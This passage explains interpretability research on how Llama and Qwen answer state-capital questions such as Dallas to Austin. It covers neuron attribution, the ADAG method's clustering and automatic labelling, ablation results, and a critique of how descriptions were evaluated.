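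flow(s → t) = (part of t's activation that comes from s / t's activation) × t's score

Suppose a "Texas" neuron supplies 2 of the 4 units of activation in a "say Austin" neuron t, which has a score of 3. The flow is then 2/4 × 3 = 1.5. Dividing by t's activation also makes the formula work for neurons with negative activations.

Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on the groups' names. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

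The "state" group may have failed because "capital" and "Dallas" provide enough information without the word "state", or because backup units hide its effect.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. On most of the questions, steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. According to its description, the neuron is active on "is" when the text refers to state capitals. The description identifies when the neuron is active, but steering was needed to show that it helps the model give the capital instead of the state.

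### Attribution profiles

In April 2026, the same four researchers introduced *ADAG*, which automatically groups and describes neurons. Earlier methods relied on the texts that strongly activate a neuron and the tokens that its output vector promotes. Both can miss the neuron's role in a particular task. For example, when Arora and colleagues studied addition, they found a neuron whose score closely tracked whether a sum ended in 7, but its description was about years such as 1797 and 2017 in texts about US presidents or historical timelines.

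*ADAG* instead measures what each neuron does on the questions being studied. For each question, it computes two lists of numbers, which together form the neuron's attribution profile:

input attribution: Attr_i = x_i · ∂z/∂x_i, for every input token i

output contribution: Contrib_j = z × ∂y_j/∂z, for every candidate next token j

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_i | the vector for input token i |
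| z | the neuron's activation |
| y_j | the logit of candidate token j |
| · | multiply matching numbers in two vectors and add up the products |

Input attribution divides the neuron's activation among the words of the question. Output contribution is the neuron's activation times the gradient, calculated separately for each of the five leading answers. The gradients follow RelP's rules, so the output contributions are estimates of the neuron's effects.

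The profile can cover effects on distant tokens. In a test on ordinary web text, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier token more than half the time. Measuring a neuron's effects only at its own position would miss these contributions.

### Grouping neurons by cause and effect

A useful group should contain neurons that respond to the same words and affect the same answers. *ADAG* compares two neurons' input attributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It does the same for their output contributions. After replacing negative values with zero, it combines the two similarities, a and b, using the harmonic mean:

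similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary average | *ADAG*'s similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The neurons in the last row respond to the same words but push the answers in largely opposite directions. If a researcher put them in one group and steered it as a whole, their effects would cancel.

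*ADAG* averages each pair's similarity over the questions for which both neurons passed the threshold. It then uses spectral clustering, which places similar neurons close together on a map with few dimensions and divides the map into groups. The researchers set the number of groups to 64.

On the capitals questions, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 10.3% when a standard clustering method used the raw profiles. The groups were also fairly even in size, but they weren't clearly separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that neurons resemble their own group much more than any other. The boundaries between groups are therefore partly arbitrary, and choosing a different number of groups could change how the neurons are divided.

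### Human and automatic descriptions

For each group, *ADAG* averages the neurons' profiles and has language models write input-based and output-based descriptions. For each kind, it keeps the description with the highest simulation score, which here measures how well the description predicts the profile. Claude Opus 4.6 then turns these two descriptions into a label of one to three words.

The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the Dallas question. The expert saw the same examples as the language models:

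| Group | Inputs, expert | Inputs, model | Outputs, expert | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, the models did about as well as the expert on inputs and much better on outputs. But the models' scores are for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same test that produced the scores, while the expert's descriptions were not selected this way.

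Choosing the best of 20 descriptions raises the score even if the typical description is no better. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The models' lead on outputs is 0.164, so a standard deviation of 0.09 would account for all of it even if their average description were only as good as the expert's. *ADAG* reports that going from 5 to 20 attempts substantially improved the input scores, so a typical attempt at describing inputs was probably worse than the expert's.

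The output test may also favour the models because Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions from them. It might predict better from its own wording than from a person's.

Choosing the best of 20 descriptions makes sense for someone who only needs good ones, because extra attempts are easy to generate. A test of whether language models are better than people at this task should also give the expert several attempts, and it should evaluate the chosen descriptions on questions that weren't used to choose them. It would also need more than one expert and more than eight groups.

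### Removing one cluster at a time

After grouping the neurons for all 50 questions, the researchers set each cluster's activations to zero and recorded the model's answers. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. These are some of the results in *ADAG*:

| Cluster removed | Most likely answer | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
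| Dallas Texas | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin, 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

Removing either of two clusters changes the model's answers in a way that fits the cluster's label. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model names the state instead of its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, its likely answers include the capitals of other states, such as "Oklahoma", which can be the start of "Oklahoma City", and "Atlanta", which ranks third at 11.8%.

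"Austin" is still the top answer without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, but its probability understates the cluster's effect. "Oklahoma" has a probability of about 0.6% when clusters with no visible effect are removed, but 22.1% when this cluster is removed. The difference between the logits for "Austin" and "Oklahoma" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it falls from ln(96.5/0.6) ≈ 5.1 to ln(52.7/22.1) ≈ 0.9. The cluster therefore accounts for most of the lead that "Austin" has over "Oklahoma".

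The label "not southern capitals" means that the cluster suppresses those answers. Removing the cluster makes "Austin" more likely, as expected. The cluster resembles the feature in Claude that discourages "Austin", although nobody has shown that the two have the same role.

Most clusters had little effect when removed alone. *ADAG* reports results for 25 clusters on the Dallas question, and removing any one of 22 left "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4%. Many of the labels are about other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", so the small effects are not surprising. But backup units in other clusters could also be hiding some effects.

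These results don't fully establish that Llama goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. If "Dallas" brought up "Texas" and "Austin" separately, and "capital" only helped to choose between them, removing the capital cluster would still produce "Texas". The California swap in Claude is better evidence for an intermediate step because changing the state changed the answer to the new state's capital.

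### Other questions and another model

The clusters come from all 50 questions, so they can be tested on other states. On the question whose answer is "Sacramento", removing the capital cluster makes "California" the top answer, at 87.1%. But removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster leaves "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points lower than after most other removals. The neurons that identify the state are evidently less concentrated in one cluster on this question than on the Dallas question.

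On the question with the answer "Atlanta", Llama tends to output "Georgia" instead. Most removals leave "Georgia" at 57% or more. Removing the cluster labelled "state name bias" reduces "Georgia" to 34.0% and makes "Atlanta" the top answer, at 43.6%. This is good evidence for the label, because removing a bias toward state names should fix this mistake.

The longer descriptions can be less convincing than the labels. The input description for the "Dallas Texas" cluster includes Dallas, but also "hard drinks", "visited" and "Virginia Beach". The model that writes the labels normally receives examples as well as descriptions, so it can produce a good label from a poor description. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the description is accurate.

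*ADAG* repeated the study on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, and found a simpler circuit. Removing the "Austin Dallas capital" cluster reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%, and removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%. *ADAG* interprets the second cluster as a general one for capitals, so its label is much too narrow. Someone who used the labels to decide which clusters to test on the Dallas question could easily have skipped this cluster.

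Single clusters are less useful on some other tasks. For the sum 18 + 24, removing or doubling any one of the tested clusters left Llama's top answer at 42. *ADAG* also found groups of neurons that influence whether Llama gives harmful medical advice.

### Steps that still needed a person

The three studies of the Dallas question leave different amounts of work to people:

| Step | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | *ADAG* |
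|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the questions | Person | Person | Person |
| Find influential units | Automatic | Automatic, with 12 neurons excluded by hand | Automatic |
| Choose units to explain | Person | Person | Automatic |
| Form groups | Person | Person | Automatic, after a person sets their number |
| Write descriptions | Person | Automatic for neurons, person for groups | Automatic |
| Change the activations | Person chooses the tests | Person chooses the tests | The same change for every cluster |
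| Judge whether the effects fit the descriptions | Person | Person | Person |

*ADAG* presents its ablations as matching the earlier results "without any human needed in the loop at all". That is fair for producing the groups and labels, but people still decided that the labels were accurate. The simulation scores measure how well a description predicts the neurons' estimated contributions. Deciding whether "Texas" is the right answer to expect after an ablation requires a separate judgement.

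Automation saves the most work in grouping and describing units. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher can usually see the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. People working by hand also have to leave out most units. The public, hand-made version of the Dallas graph for Google's Gemma contains 22 features in five groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts 1,182 features above its influence threshold for the same question, and its automatic method sorts 458 of them into eight groups.

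In a newer method, from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model reads descriptions of the features and sorts them into groups. The model starts with the 50 most influential features, adds the others in batches of 50, and then merges or removes groups. It takes the prompt into account, so for the Dallas question it might group the neighbouring southern states together but keep Texas separate. Grouping the features costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. On 15 graphs, the groups scored as well as hand-made ones, or slightly better, on two automatic measures.

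Unlike *ADAG*, this method needs good descriptions before it forms the groups. A feature with a misleading description could end up in the wrong group even if its measured effects are clear.

*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, presents a system of several agents that automates reading the graph itself. The agents follow the graph's connections to answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, but a person still has to choose the questions.
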